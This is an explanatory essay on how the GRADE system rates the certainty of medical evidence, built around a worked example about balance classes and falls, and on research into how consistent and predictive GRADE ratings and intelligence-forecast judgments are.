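The best evidence of this kind comes from Canada, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined forecasts by government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Two outside experts coded the outcomes. By Riehle's account, the analysts had 5% false negatives and 7% false positives, though only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to judge. In a 2014 paper on 1,514 of the forecasts, Mandel and Barnes found good calibration, and the errors came mainly from analysts expressing more uncertainty than their record justified. These results are encouraging, but they come from one division in one country, and its analysts were already attaching numbers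 to many of their judgments, which most analysts elsewhere don't do.

In a 2016 American review, ODNI's graders found that 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for products from the Office of Naval Intelligence. They rated 45% of all judgments "unclear", and a high accuracy rate means less if graders can't tell what many of the judgments were predicting.

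Under British standards, analytical judgments should be falsifiable and include a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe (PHIA, 2025). "The ceasefire is likely to hold until 30 June" meets that requirement, and on 1 July someone can check whether the ceasefire held and record the result with those of other judgments rated "likely".

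## How does GRADE turn a set of studies into one of four ratings?

Intelligence analysts have detailed rules for grading a single report and for wording a finished judgment, but much looser rules for the step in between, weighing all the reports together. GRADE is medicine's procedure for that step. Reviewers gather all the studies they can find on a question, then rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome that matters to patients.

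### What GRADE replaced

The first medical schemes ranked individual studies by type. Kavanagh (2009), in *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines*, traces them to McMaster University in Canada, where researchers put randomized trials at the top and case reports and expert opinion at the bottom. In a randomized trial, patients are assigned to treatments by chance, so the groups should be similar in other respects. But if studies are ranked by type alone, a small trial in which half the patients were lost to follow-up gets the same grade as a large, careful one.

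Many organisations then built their own systems. Twelve assessors compared six of these systems, from Australia, Britain and the United States, and agreed poorly about how sensible each one was. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) adds that earlier systems often failed to separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the advice.

Guidelines on sepsis show the confusion this can cause. In 2004 an international group advised doctors to start intravenous antibiotics quickly and graded this advice E, the lowest grade, because no randomized trial supported it. In 2008 the group used GRADE and gave nearly the same advice a 1B for patients in shock and a 1D for the rest. The 1 means a strong recommendation, while B and D mean moderate and very low certainty. The E rated only the evidence and the 1 rates only the advice, so the two aren't comparable, though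 Kavanagh finds the change from E to 1 inexplicable. Kavanagh has a better case against the B, since the studies published between 2004 and 2008 weren't randomized either and found what earlier ones had found.

The working group published GRADE in 2004, and according to *What is GRADE?*, more than 100 organisations now officially endorse it. By 2025 its guidance was spread over two decades of papers, some of them out of date. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for a simplified version, Core GRADE. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's main developers, led the seven *BMJ* articles on Core GRADE, which the procedure below follows.

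### From a question to a starting level

Suppose a panel wants to know whether weekly balance classes prevent injuries from falls. It first specifies the population (people over 70 who live at home), the intervention (the class), the comparison (no class) and the outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues have guideline panels classify outcomes as critical or as important but not critical. This panel treats an injury from a fall within a year as critical and a strained muscle as important. The rest of the example covers only injuries from falls.

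A search finds five randomized trials with 2,400 people in total, half of whom were assigned to classes. Of the 1,200 people assigned to classes, 96 had an injury, compared with 120 of the 1,200 who were not. That gives a relative risk of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 0.62 to 1.03.

The panel converts the relative risk into absolute numbers, because halving a risk can mean going from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. At a baseline risk of 100 injuries per 1,000 people, a relative risk of 0.80 means 80 injuries, or 20 fewer. The confidence interval runs from 38 fewer to 3 more.

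Next the panel decides which claim to rate its certainty in. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds: no effect, and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. The panel chooses the second and sets it at 10 fewer injuries per 1,000. The estimate of 20 fewer is beyond that, so the panel rates its certainty that classes bring an important reduction. If the estimate had been 5 fewer, it would have rated its certainty that classes make little or no difference.

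Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomized studies at low. This is because people who choose to take a balance class, for example, may already be fitter than those who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove the whole difference. A non-randomized study can still give high-certainty evidence in some cases. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Perforations are rare in people who haven't had the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of this harm without a comparison group.

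### Five reasons to rate down

The first reason is risk of bias. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers judge each study as low or high risk by checking, for example, whether participants and staff knew who was getting the treatment and how many results are missing. No rule fixes how many flaws make a study high risk. The paper cites three reviews that set the limit at one, two and three flaws respectively, and acknowledges that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

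Reviewers then consider the studies together. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight (the suggested cut-offs are 55% and 65%), reviewers usually rate down. Otherwise they compare the results of the high-risk and low-risk studies. For example, corticosteroids for pneumonia shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days in high-risk trials but by only 1.0 day in low-risk ones, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials and didn't rate down. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have used all the trials and still not rated down, because the flaws would seem to have had little effect on the results.

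Nobody can blind the participants in a balance class. This matters here because the participants reported their own injuries, whereas it would hardly matter if the outcome were death. Someone who had gone to a class every week might be less inclined to mention a bruise. All five trials are therefore at high risk of bias, and the panel rates the evidence down from high to moderate.

Inconsistency means unexplained differences between the studies' results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Many reviewers also use I², the percentage of the variation between results that is not due to chance. I² can mislead because very precise studies can produce a high value even when their results differ little.

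The rating for inconsistency also depends on the threshold reviewers choose. Thirteen trials of painkiller injections around the knee after joint replacement had an I² of 95%. Twelve of them favoured the injections, so there is no serious inconsistency about whether the injections relieve pain at all. But if patients care only about a reduction of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, five of the 13 trials fell short, and reviewers should rate down.

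Reviewers should also write down a few possible explanations for inconsistency before they see the results, and say which group they expect to benefit more, to guard against explanations invented afterwards. In one review of when to start HIV drugs in people with tuberculosis, the reviewers expected early treatment to do worse in people with few immune cells, but the data tended to show the opposite. In the invented example, the five estimates of relative risk range from 0.72 to 0.88 and their intervals overlap, so the panel doesn't rate down.

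Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes antibody drugs that reduced deaths from covid-19 in trials in 2020 and 2021. When the Omicron variant spread, laboratory tests suggested that the drugs no longer neutralised the virus well. A World Health Organization panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. Another common mismatch is a substitute outcome, such as bone density when patients care about fractures.

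Reviewers can compare results across age groups if some trials enrol older people and others younger ones. If all the trials enrol younger people, reviewers must infer from biology or similar treatments whether older people would respond the same way. Perillat and Mercuri (2022) argue that GRADE's instructions should discuss such reasoning about mechanisms more explicitly, since raters seem unable to avoid it. The balance trials enrolled people over 70 who lived at home, which matches the question, but a panel advising nursing homes might have rated the evidence down.

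For imprecision, the panel checks whether the confidence interval crosses its threshold of 10 fewer injuries. The interval runs from 38 fewer to 3 more, so the panel rates down again, from moderate to low. Guyatt and colleagues usually go down two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, as in a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, where the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Three extra injuries is well below the panel's threshold of 10, so the panel goes down only one level.

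An interval that doesn't cross the threshold can still be a problem when the effect is implausibly large, because early trials with spectacular results often fail to replicate. If the relative reduction is more than 40%, or perhaps 30%, reviewers compare the total number of participants with the optimal information size. This is the number that one well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect, usually with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect. A standard formula for it is:

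people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

p₀ is the risk without treatment, and p₁ is the risk with it. If p₀ is 10% and the relative reduction is 25%, p₁ is 7.5% and the required sample size is about 2,000 people per group, or 4,000 in total.

Suppose the panel had found only one trial, with 6 injuries among 200 people in classes and 20 among 200 others. The relative risk would be 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.73. Reviewers would consider rating this result down two levels, even though it looks more convincing than the result of the five trials because the whole interval is beyond the threshold. The trial has only a tenth of the 4,000 people needed. The top of its interval is also six times the bottom, and for a large effect, a ratio of three is enough for reviewers to consider this.

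The last reason is publication bias, which arises when researchers or companies don't publish studies because of their results. US regulators had records of 74 antidepressant trials. They considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared with the results presented as positive.

Reviewers can look for missing studies by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a shortage of small studies with unfavourable results suggests that some are missing. Statistical tests for such gaps need at least ten studies. With five, the panel can check for registered trials that never reported results, and be wary if the five trials are all small and paid for by industry. If it finds neither problem, the final rating stays low.

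### Rating up, and the standard phrases

Reviewers can also rate up non-randomized studies that have no serious flaws. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can justify raising the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can justify raising it two, because a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to produce such a large effect. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which merits a one-level increase.

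A larger effect at a larger dose can also justify rating up, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee. The heaviest coffee drinkers also smoked the most, and smoking was the cause.

GRADE has a standard phrase for each rating:

- high: the treatment "reduces" injuries
- moderate: it "likely" or "probably" reduces them
- low: it "may" reduce them
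- very low: "we are very uncertain" whether it does

The panel therefore reports that balance classes may bring an important reduction in injuries from falls. Readers of intelligence assessments could misread GRADE's wording. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% in an American assessment, but in GRADE it means moderate certainty, with no percentage attached.

Core GRADE is simpler than earlier versions. It drops the separate thresholds for moderate and large effects, which raters had found hard to use, and sorts studies into only two levels of risk of bias. Raters no longer have to consider rating down twice for inconsistency. Core GRADE keeps two of the three reasons to rate up listed in the *GRADE Handbook*. Core GRADE also covers only comparisons between two options, whereas the full version can handle a network of many treatments.

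### How another threshold changes the rating

The panel's threshold of 10 injuries per 1,000 was a value judgment, and a different threshold can change the rating. Guyatt and colleagues show this with a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers would rate the evidence down for imprecision if they set the threshold at 10 deaths, but not if they set it at 5.

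In the balance example, a different threshold can also reverse the conclusion:

| Threshold (fewer injuries per 1,000) | Conclusion that the panel rates | Levels lost for bias | Levels lost for imprecision | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (any reduction counts) | Classes reduce injuries | 1 | 1 | Low |
| 10 | Classes bring an important reduction | 1 | 1 | Low |
| 25 | Classes have little to no benefit | 0 | 1 | Moderate |
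| 40 | Classes have little to no benefit | 0 | 0 | High |

With a threshold of 25 or 40, the estimate of 20 fewer is too small to count as important, so the panel instead rates the conclusion that classes have "little to no benefit". It also stops rating down for bias, because Guyatt and colleagues don't rate down when the likely bias works against the conclusion. If people in classes under-reported their injuries, the true benefit is even smaller than the estimate, which makes this conclusion safer. A panel that wasn't sure which way the bias ran would still rate down, reaching low certainty at 25 and moderate at 40.

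A threshold of 40 would be hard to defend for broken hips but might be reasonable for bruises. Depending on the threshold, the same trials can support "classes may bring an important reduction" or, with high certainty, "classes have little to no benefit". These statements don't contradict each other, because the first uses a threshold of 10 injuries and the second uses 40. A reader who sees only the statement and its rating can't tell which threshold was used.

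The switch is also abrupt. At a threshold of 19, classes "may" have an important benefit, and at 21 they "likely" have little to no benefit, though no one could claim the trials distinguish between the two. Raters can partly correct this. Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking which phrase gives the right message, so a panel that finds "likely" too strong can rate down twice for imprecision and write "may".

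### Why the strength of a recommendation is separate

After rating the evidence, a panel still has to decide what to advise. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues, high-certainty evidence shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer prolongs life by a few months on average. But the chemotherapy also causes harm, and patients differ on whether the extra time is worth it, so the panel may make only a weak recommendation.

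A strong recommendation on weak evidence is harder to justify. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, contains Guyatt's table of five such situations:

- A treatment may save lives in a life-threatening situation, and its harms aren't prohibitive.
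- The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is substantial and well established (a reason to recommend against).
- Two options seem to work about equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two options are known to work equally well, and one may be more harmful.
- A treatment may cause catastrophic harm.

In each case, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. For example, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza, though the only evidence came from seasonal influenza. It did so because avian influenza kills many patients and there was no good alternative.

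Panels make such recommendations often. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) covers eight Irish national guidelines that used GRADE. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) covers guidelines from American cardiology and oncology societies, which have their own grading systems. The shares below are calculated from the counts in the two papers.

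| Guidelines | Strong recommendations that rest on low-certainty evidence or none | Of those assessed, how many fit one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|
| Irish national guidelines | 96 of 151 (64%) | 55 of 78 (71%) |
| US cardiology | 232 of 715 (32%) | 26 of 232 (11%) |
| US oncology | 122 of 531 (23%) | 40 of 122 (33%) |

Chong and colleagues also collected earlier figures for the first of these shares, which was more than 50% at the World Health Organization, 47% at the Infectious Diseases Society of America and 12% in UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook.

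The Irish panels may look better in the last column partly because of their subjects. Half of their guidelines dealt with emergencies, and the exception for life-threatening situations accounted for most of the justified cases. The researchers also assigned the exceptions afterwards. None of the Irish guidelines mentioned one, so it is unclear whether the panels had them in mind.

Some of the recommendations that fit no exception look harmless. Most of the Irish ones were about local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. One of Yao and colleagues' American examples tells doctors to calculate each patient's risks before a heart-valve procedure, which hardly needs a trial to support it. More worryingly, Chong and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that panels make strong recommendations because they fear doctors will ignore conditional ones, or because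 they trust a treatment despite having rated its evidence as low. In those cases the strong recommendation hides the doubt that the panel recorded in its evidence rating.

### Do the rules have a theory behind them?

Kavanagh objects that raters trade off things as different as sparse data and a dose-response effect, which can be "neither added nor subtracted". *The evolution of GRADE (part 3)* reports that the first three versions of GRADE gave no theoretical or empirical justification for their criteria.

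In the balance example, the panel wouldn't have rated down for imprecision if the interval had stopped at 11 fewer injuries, but it would have rated the evidence down a whole level if the interval had stopped at 9 fewer. A flaw that affects all five trials carries the same penalty, and the procedure includes no reason for treating the two equally.

Mercuri and Baigrie (2018) compare GRADE's levels with the Bayesian approach, in which confidence is a probability that changes with the evidence. If the five trials were free of bias and someone had no prior view about balance classes, the probability that classes reduce injuries at all would be about 96%. Under GRADE, the panel would still rate down because the interval just crosses the line of no effect, and would say that classes "likely" reduce injuries. A Bayesian would also have to estimate how much the lack of blinding matters, which is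 difficult but would make the size of the correction explicit.

GRADE's defenders can point out that some of the rules have evidence behind them. The thresholds for rating up come from modelling how large an effect a hidden difference between groups could plausibly produce, and the antidepressant trials show that publication bias is real. But the defenders' main reply is that GRADE was never meant to work like a formula. Schünemann and colleagues write that it still requires judgment but makes the judgments explicit, so that people can see where they disagree.

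Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions* goes further and says that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. One reader thought GRADE gave too high a rating to a single trial with very few events. The reply said the reader must have applied GRADE wrongly and listed several ways to reach a lower rating. Another reader asked about a relative risk of 0.88 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. The reply favoured rating down twice for imprecision, but accepted rating down once if the evidence had already lost a level in another domain and "very low" seemed too harsh overall.

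This largely answers the complaint about arithmetic, since raters who adjust the total to fit their overall impression aren't adding and subtracting. But it also means the domains don't fully determine the rating. A panel may settle on "low" first and then choose deductions that produce it, and another panel with a different impression could reach "moderate" under the same rules.

The deductions are still useful if readers can see them. A reader who thinks that people rarely forget to report an injury can restore the level that the balance trials lost for bias and treat the evidence as moderate. Kavanagh would instead have clinicians use their own expertise and consider a guideline's clinical context and its authors' credentials and conflicts of interest. That would give the reader much less to check.

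## Do GRADE raters agree, and do their ratings predict what later studies find?

Readers can check a GRADE rating because the panel lists its reasons. That helps less if a second panel, given the same trials, would give different reasons and a different rating. Researchers have tested this several times, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) conclude that raters can reproduce each other's ratings, in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, write that experienced reviewers' conclusions from the same evidence "can differ greatly". Fewer researchers have tested whether highly rated findings hold up better than poorly rated ones, and their results are less encouraging.

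### How far raters agree

The GRADE group first tested the scheme on its own members. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Briss and colleagues, 2005), 17 people who had used other grading systems rated the evidence on 12 questions, such as whether to treat depression with SSRIs or with tricyclics, an older class of drugs. They all worked from the same prepared summaries and were told not to second-guess them. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40 across 46 outcomes and 0.27 for the overall rating on each question.

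One outcome was fatal poisoning. National statistics showed 58 deaths per 100,000 years of treatment with tricyclics and 1 with SSRIs. Four raters called this evidence moderate, seven low and six very low. After discussion, they settled on moderate because the association was so strong.

Atkins and colleagues report that discussion easily resolved most disagreements, but some of the discussions changed the rules. Six raters graded the overall evidence on whether to use the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis as moderate, three as low and eight as very low. The group then settled on high, which none of them had chosen, after agreeing that the best evidence should set the overall rating if every outcome favours the same option. Changing the rules is a reasonable way to improve a draft scheme, but later panels can't settle their disagreements that way.

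Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, tried GRADE on three reviews from their own research centre, about a lung infection in infants, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fractures. Two experienced reviewers rated each one independently. The reviewers disagreed partly about what the lowest grade, "very low", meant. Some gave at least "low" to any question with even one study and used "very low" only when there was no evidence at all.

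Berkman and colleagues recruited 22 experienced reviewers, most of them from nine North American centres that write evidence reviews for the US government. The reviewers graded ten bodies of evidence on antidepressants and arthritis drugs under a US adaptation of GRADE, first alone and then with a colleague. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to most ratings falling in one category.

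The table gives the figures for reviewers working alone. A percentage means raw agreement, which Hartling and colleagues reported when at least one rater had given every item the same rating, so kappa couldn't be calculated.

| Judgment | Hartling: infants | Hartling: shoulders | Hartling: hips | Berkman: randomized trials | Berkman: observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
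| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | not reported separately |

Agreement on precision was poor in both studies. To judge precision, raters need a threshold for what counts as an important effect, and reviews didn't usually set one. Raters also had no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold unless someone had done a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of the studies under review. But *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023) cites research in which raters were most consistent about precision and risk of bias, and found indirectness the hardest to judge.

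Some of the high figures are less impressive than they look. The 100% agreement on directness came from raters who called everything direct. Hartling's reviewers probably agreed so well about consistency because they used cut-offs, usually calling results inconsistent if I² was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. Berkman and colleagues told their reviewers how good each study was, so the 0.67 for risk of bias doesn't reflect any disagreement about the quality of individual studies.

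Agreement on the overall grade was only 0.20 across Berkman's ten exercises, and agreement on the domains didn't predict agreement on the grade. One possible reason is that the centres could combine the domains by GRADE's rules, their own points system or general judgment. Discussion in pairs raised agreement about the precision of trials from 0.23 to 0.47, but agreement on the overall grade rose only to 0.24. Two colleagues could settle their differences and still disagree with pairs at other centres. Agreement was substantial on the one exercise that came with a meta-analysis, so the scheme may work well enough on simple evidence.

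### Why one study calls GRADE reproducible

Mustafa and colleagues had 10 research-methods students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rate 16 outcomes after two training exercises. Everyone recorded a first impression and then applied GRADE. Reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. This is the most useful comparison in these studies because it compares the same people's ratings with and without GRADE. However, part of the gain may come from taking a second, longer look at the evidence.

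The figures of 0.66 and 0.72 look far better than Berkman's 0.20, but they measure something different. They are for two raters, and they rise with more raters just as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For two, three and four raters, one group's figures would be 0.66, 0.74 and 0.79, and the other's 0.72, 0.80 and 0.84. (The abstract seems to list the two groups in the opposite order for three and four raters.) Working backwards from two raters to one gives

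reliability of one rater = reliability of two / (2 − reliability of two)

which is 0.66 / 1.34 = 0.49 for a student and 0.72 / 1.28 = 0.56 for a Working Group member.

A coefficient that behaves like this normally also gives credit for near misses, which the plain kappa in the 2005 pilot didn't. If the pilot's four levels are scored from 1 to 4, the published counts give an intraclass correlation of about 0.74 for a single rater, compared with a kappa of 0.40 for the same votes. (This calculation treats one impossible count, 19 raters out of 17, as 10.) On about two-thirds of the outcomes, all the votes fell on one level or on two neighbouring ones.

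Nobody can tell from the published figures whether agreement has improved since 2005. The pilot's questions ranged from drugs that prevent blood clots after a heart attack to fluoride in drinking water, and a wide spread of items raises an intraclass correlation. The raters of 2005 were therefore not necessarily better than the trained raters of 2013.

Having most ratings in one category also lowered some of the pilot's kappas, as it did for the dogs' eyes. On the question about hormone therapy after menopause, 11 of 13 raters rated the evidence high for every outcome and the other two rated it moderate, yet kappa was −0.08.

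Even a one-level difference matters to readers. A panel that lowers its rating from "moderate" to "low" replaces "probably reduces" with "may reduce", and normally can no longer make a strong recommendation. These studies most plausibly show that raters can usually tell strong evidence from weak, but often disagree about which of two neighbouring levels to choose.

Newer results look similar. In *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 comparison in which 13 people who had taken a methods course rated four networks of treatments using both GRADE and CINeMA, a semi-automated alternative. Agreement ranged from 0.49 with GRADE to 0.73 with CINeMA, except on one large network, where raters using CINeMA barely agreed. In the survey, the assessors called GRADE transparent but slow and open to subjectivity.

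Review teams sometimes publish figures for how well their own members agreed. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), one reviewer's kappas with three colleagues were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00. Readers can't tell from these figures whether another team would have reached the same ratings. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* (2026), an overview of reviews on acupuncture for swallowing problems after a stroke, rated all the outcomes again because its reviewers didn't trust the GRADE ratings in those reviews to be equally strict.

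### Agreement about single trials

Reviewers also disagree when they judge each trial's risk of bias, a stage that raters skip when they work from finished summaries. Many reviewers use a Cochrane tool called RoB 2 for this. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews.

*RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the new version of the tool, reports that studies had found only moderate reliability for the earlier version and that reviewers weren't sure whether a trial without blinding should automatically count as high risk. In *Poor reliability between Cochrane reviewers and blinded external reviewers*, Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues compared Cochrane authors' judgments of physical therapy trials with those of external reviewers who hadn't seen the Cochrane judgments, and found that the two sets agreed poorly.

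The revision doesn't seem to have solved this. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the new tool to the main outcome of each trial in a random sample, and agreement was low. In *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023) found that the tool was useful but difficult to use and took a lot of staff time. Reviewers are supposed to apply it to each outcome separately, but Minozzi (2022) found that many reviewers instead gave each trial a single judgment, and that this was more common in weaker reviews.

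Two teams that start from the published trials would therefore probably agree less than the studies with shared summaries suggest.

### Cut-offs and rounding

A team can raise agreement by replacing judgment with a cut-off. For *Clinical and Sociodemographic Correlates of Poor Medication Adherence* (2026), a review about people with bipolar disorder, the reviewers rated evidence down whenever I² reached 50%. Any two raters can apply that rule identically, but it can penalise good evidence. When studies are of similar size, I² is roughly

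I² = variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + sampling variance of one study)

Suppose the true effect of a painkiller varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale. If each trial has a standard error of 4 points, I² is 4 / (4 + 16) = 20%. If the trials are much larger and the standard error is 1 point, I² is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. The drug's effect varies by the same small amount in both cases, but a rater following the rule would rate down only the larger trials. A rater who instead looked at how far apart the estimates are, as GRADE's developers advise, would see that 2 points hardly matter.

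When judging imprecision, raters often check only the confidence interval and forget to ask whether the trials enrolled enough people. Even raters who remember can disagree, because the number needed, called the optimal information size, depends on the effect they assume. At a baseline risk of 10%, the standard formula requires about 4,000 people to detect a 25% relative reduction and about 2,700 to detect a 30% one. Evidence from 3,000 people would therefore fail the check if the rater assumed a 25% reduction but pass if the rater assumed 30%. In one comparison of malaria treatments, the result of the check also depended on the assumed effect. It is reasonable to call imprecision a borderline concern in such cases, but GRADE requires the rater to either lower the rating by a whole level or leave it unchanged.

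Rounding of this kind can turn a small difference of opinion into a large difference in ratings. Suppose two raters consider risk of bias, inconsistency and imprecision. One thinks each problem should lower the rating by 0.4 of a level, rounds each down to zero and rates the evidence high. The other thinks each should lower it by 0.6, rounds each up to one and rates the evidence very low. If they had added first and rounded once, their totals of 1.2 and 1.8 would have given moderate and low. A panel can reduce this problem by reporting where in a category its rating lies, for example "low, but close to moderate".

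### Do highly rated findings hold up better?

Even raters who agreed perfectly could be giving high ratings to findings that later studies contradict. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether ratings predict later results. The researchers took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had rated high, each with more than eight randomized trials, and cut them back to their earliest trials (the first four or six, for example), which gave 160 smaller bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these under the US version of GRADE, two to each, without knowing the final results. Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56.

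An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance hadn't changed. In an earlier survey, 208 people who produce or use reviews expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to stay stable, and at most 33% of those with the bottom grade. By the strictest of three definitions, Gartlehner and colleagues found 71% and 54%. High-rated estimates were stable more often than bottom-rated ones, but the gap was about a third of what respondents expected. Discrimination, which measures how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones, was between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

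Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, attribute the mismatch to grades that were generally too low, but still consider GRADE a suitable way to convey uncertainty. Their explanation fits the bottom grade, where far more estimates held up than users expected. It doesn't explain why the top grade did worse than expected, but the evidence for that is thin because only 17 of the 160 estimates received a high grade. Of those, 12 (71%) held up. If the true rate were 86%, 12 or fewer would still hold up about 8% of the time.

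The design also favoured the weak grades, because the final estimate included the early trials and so stayed closer to their result. If early trials found 20 fewer injuries per 1,000, later trials found no effect, and each set had half the weight, the final estimate would be 10 fewer per 1,000.

A more serious limitation is that every body of evidence in the sample ended up with a high rating. This excluded questions on which the evidence stayed poor or contradictory, as well as most of the famous reversals. For example, observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy cuts heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and a large randomized trial later suggested the opposite. GRADE would have given the observational evidence a low starting rating, but the sample contains only randomized trials, so the results don't reflect that.

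### What happens when reviews are updated

Cochrane updates many of its reviews, so researchers can compare the ratings before and after an update. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, started with 608 reviews from 2013 and 2014. By March 2020, 151 had an update with usable data. The rating for the main outcome was the same in 103 of them, lower in 28 and higher in 20. Only six had risen to high.

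So a low rating usually stays low, at least for six years or so, but that doesn't show it was right. It may stay low because nobody ran a better trial, or because people who update a review can see the old rating. Some changes in ratings may be due to different raters rather than new evidence. In Berkman's study, two reviewers at the same centre independently gave the same evidence the same overall grade only about 46% of the time.

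Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, compared 207 Cochrane reviews with their updates. They grouped very low with low and moderate with high, and report that evidence in the lower group had 2.1 times the odds of changing. Their statistical test compares the number of reviews that moved up a group with the number that moved down, not the rate of change in each group. Among the reviews with usable effect sizes, 33 moved up and 16 moved down. The rates depend on how many of those reviews started in each group. Low-rated evidence would have changed about twice as often as high-rated evidence if half had started in the lower group, but about equally often if two-thirds had.

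Djulbegovic and colleagues also compared odds ratios before and after each update to see whether the estimates changed as well as the ratings (an odds ratio of 1 means that the treatment makes no difference). On average, the new odds ratio differed from the old one by a factor of 1.02, both where ratings had risen and where they had fallen. A doubling and a halving cancel out in this average, so it can be close to 1 even when individual estimates change a lot. Regardless of direction, the typical change was a factor of 1.12 where the rating rose, 1.21 where it fell and 1.13 where it stayed the same.

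Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that methods for appraising evidence urgently need refinement, because a low rating wasn't associated with a different effect. The data seem too weak to support that conclusion. For the 16 reviews whose rating fell, the confidence interval for the average change ran from 0.44 to 2.37, wide enough to include a doubling of the odds ratio. In 71 cases the update had added a single trial. The most direct test would be whether estimates that started with a low rating moved further than those that started with a high one, and the comparison doesn't show this.

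The evidence is better for some of the factors that go into a rating. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which trials exaggerated effects by an average of 11% if their method of randomizing was inadequate or unclear, 7% if staff might have foreseen who would get which treatment, and 13% if double-blinding was absent or unclear.

The same research also shows why a fixed penalty for bias is crude. If a lack of blinding multiplies the odds ratio by 0.87, a true ratio of 0.92 appears as 0.80, and more than half of the apparent benefit is bias. A true ratio of 0.34 appears as 0.30, a difference that would hardly change anyone's decision. Lowering the rating by one level in both cases treats a serious problem and a trivial one the same way. GRADE's developers do let raters ignore a bias that couldn't change the conclusion, but raters have to recognize those cases themselves.

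### Is a rating a forecast?

GRADE's defenders can reply that certainty ratings are about the truth, not about what later studies will estimate. An estimate can be stable and wrong if every new trial repeats the same flaw. It can also change a lot without crossing the threshold that the panel cared about. And low certainty means that the evidence for an estimate is weak, not that the estimate is probably wrong.

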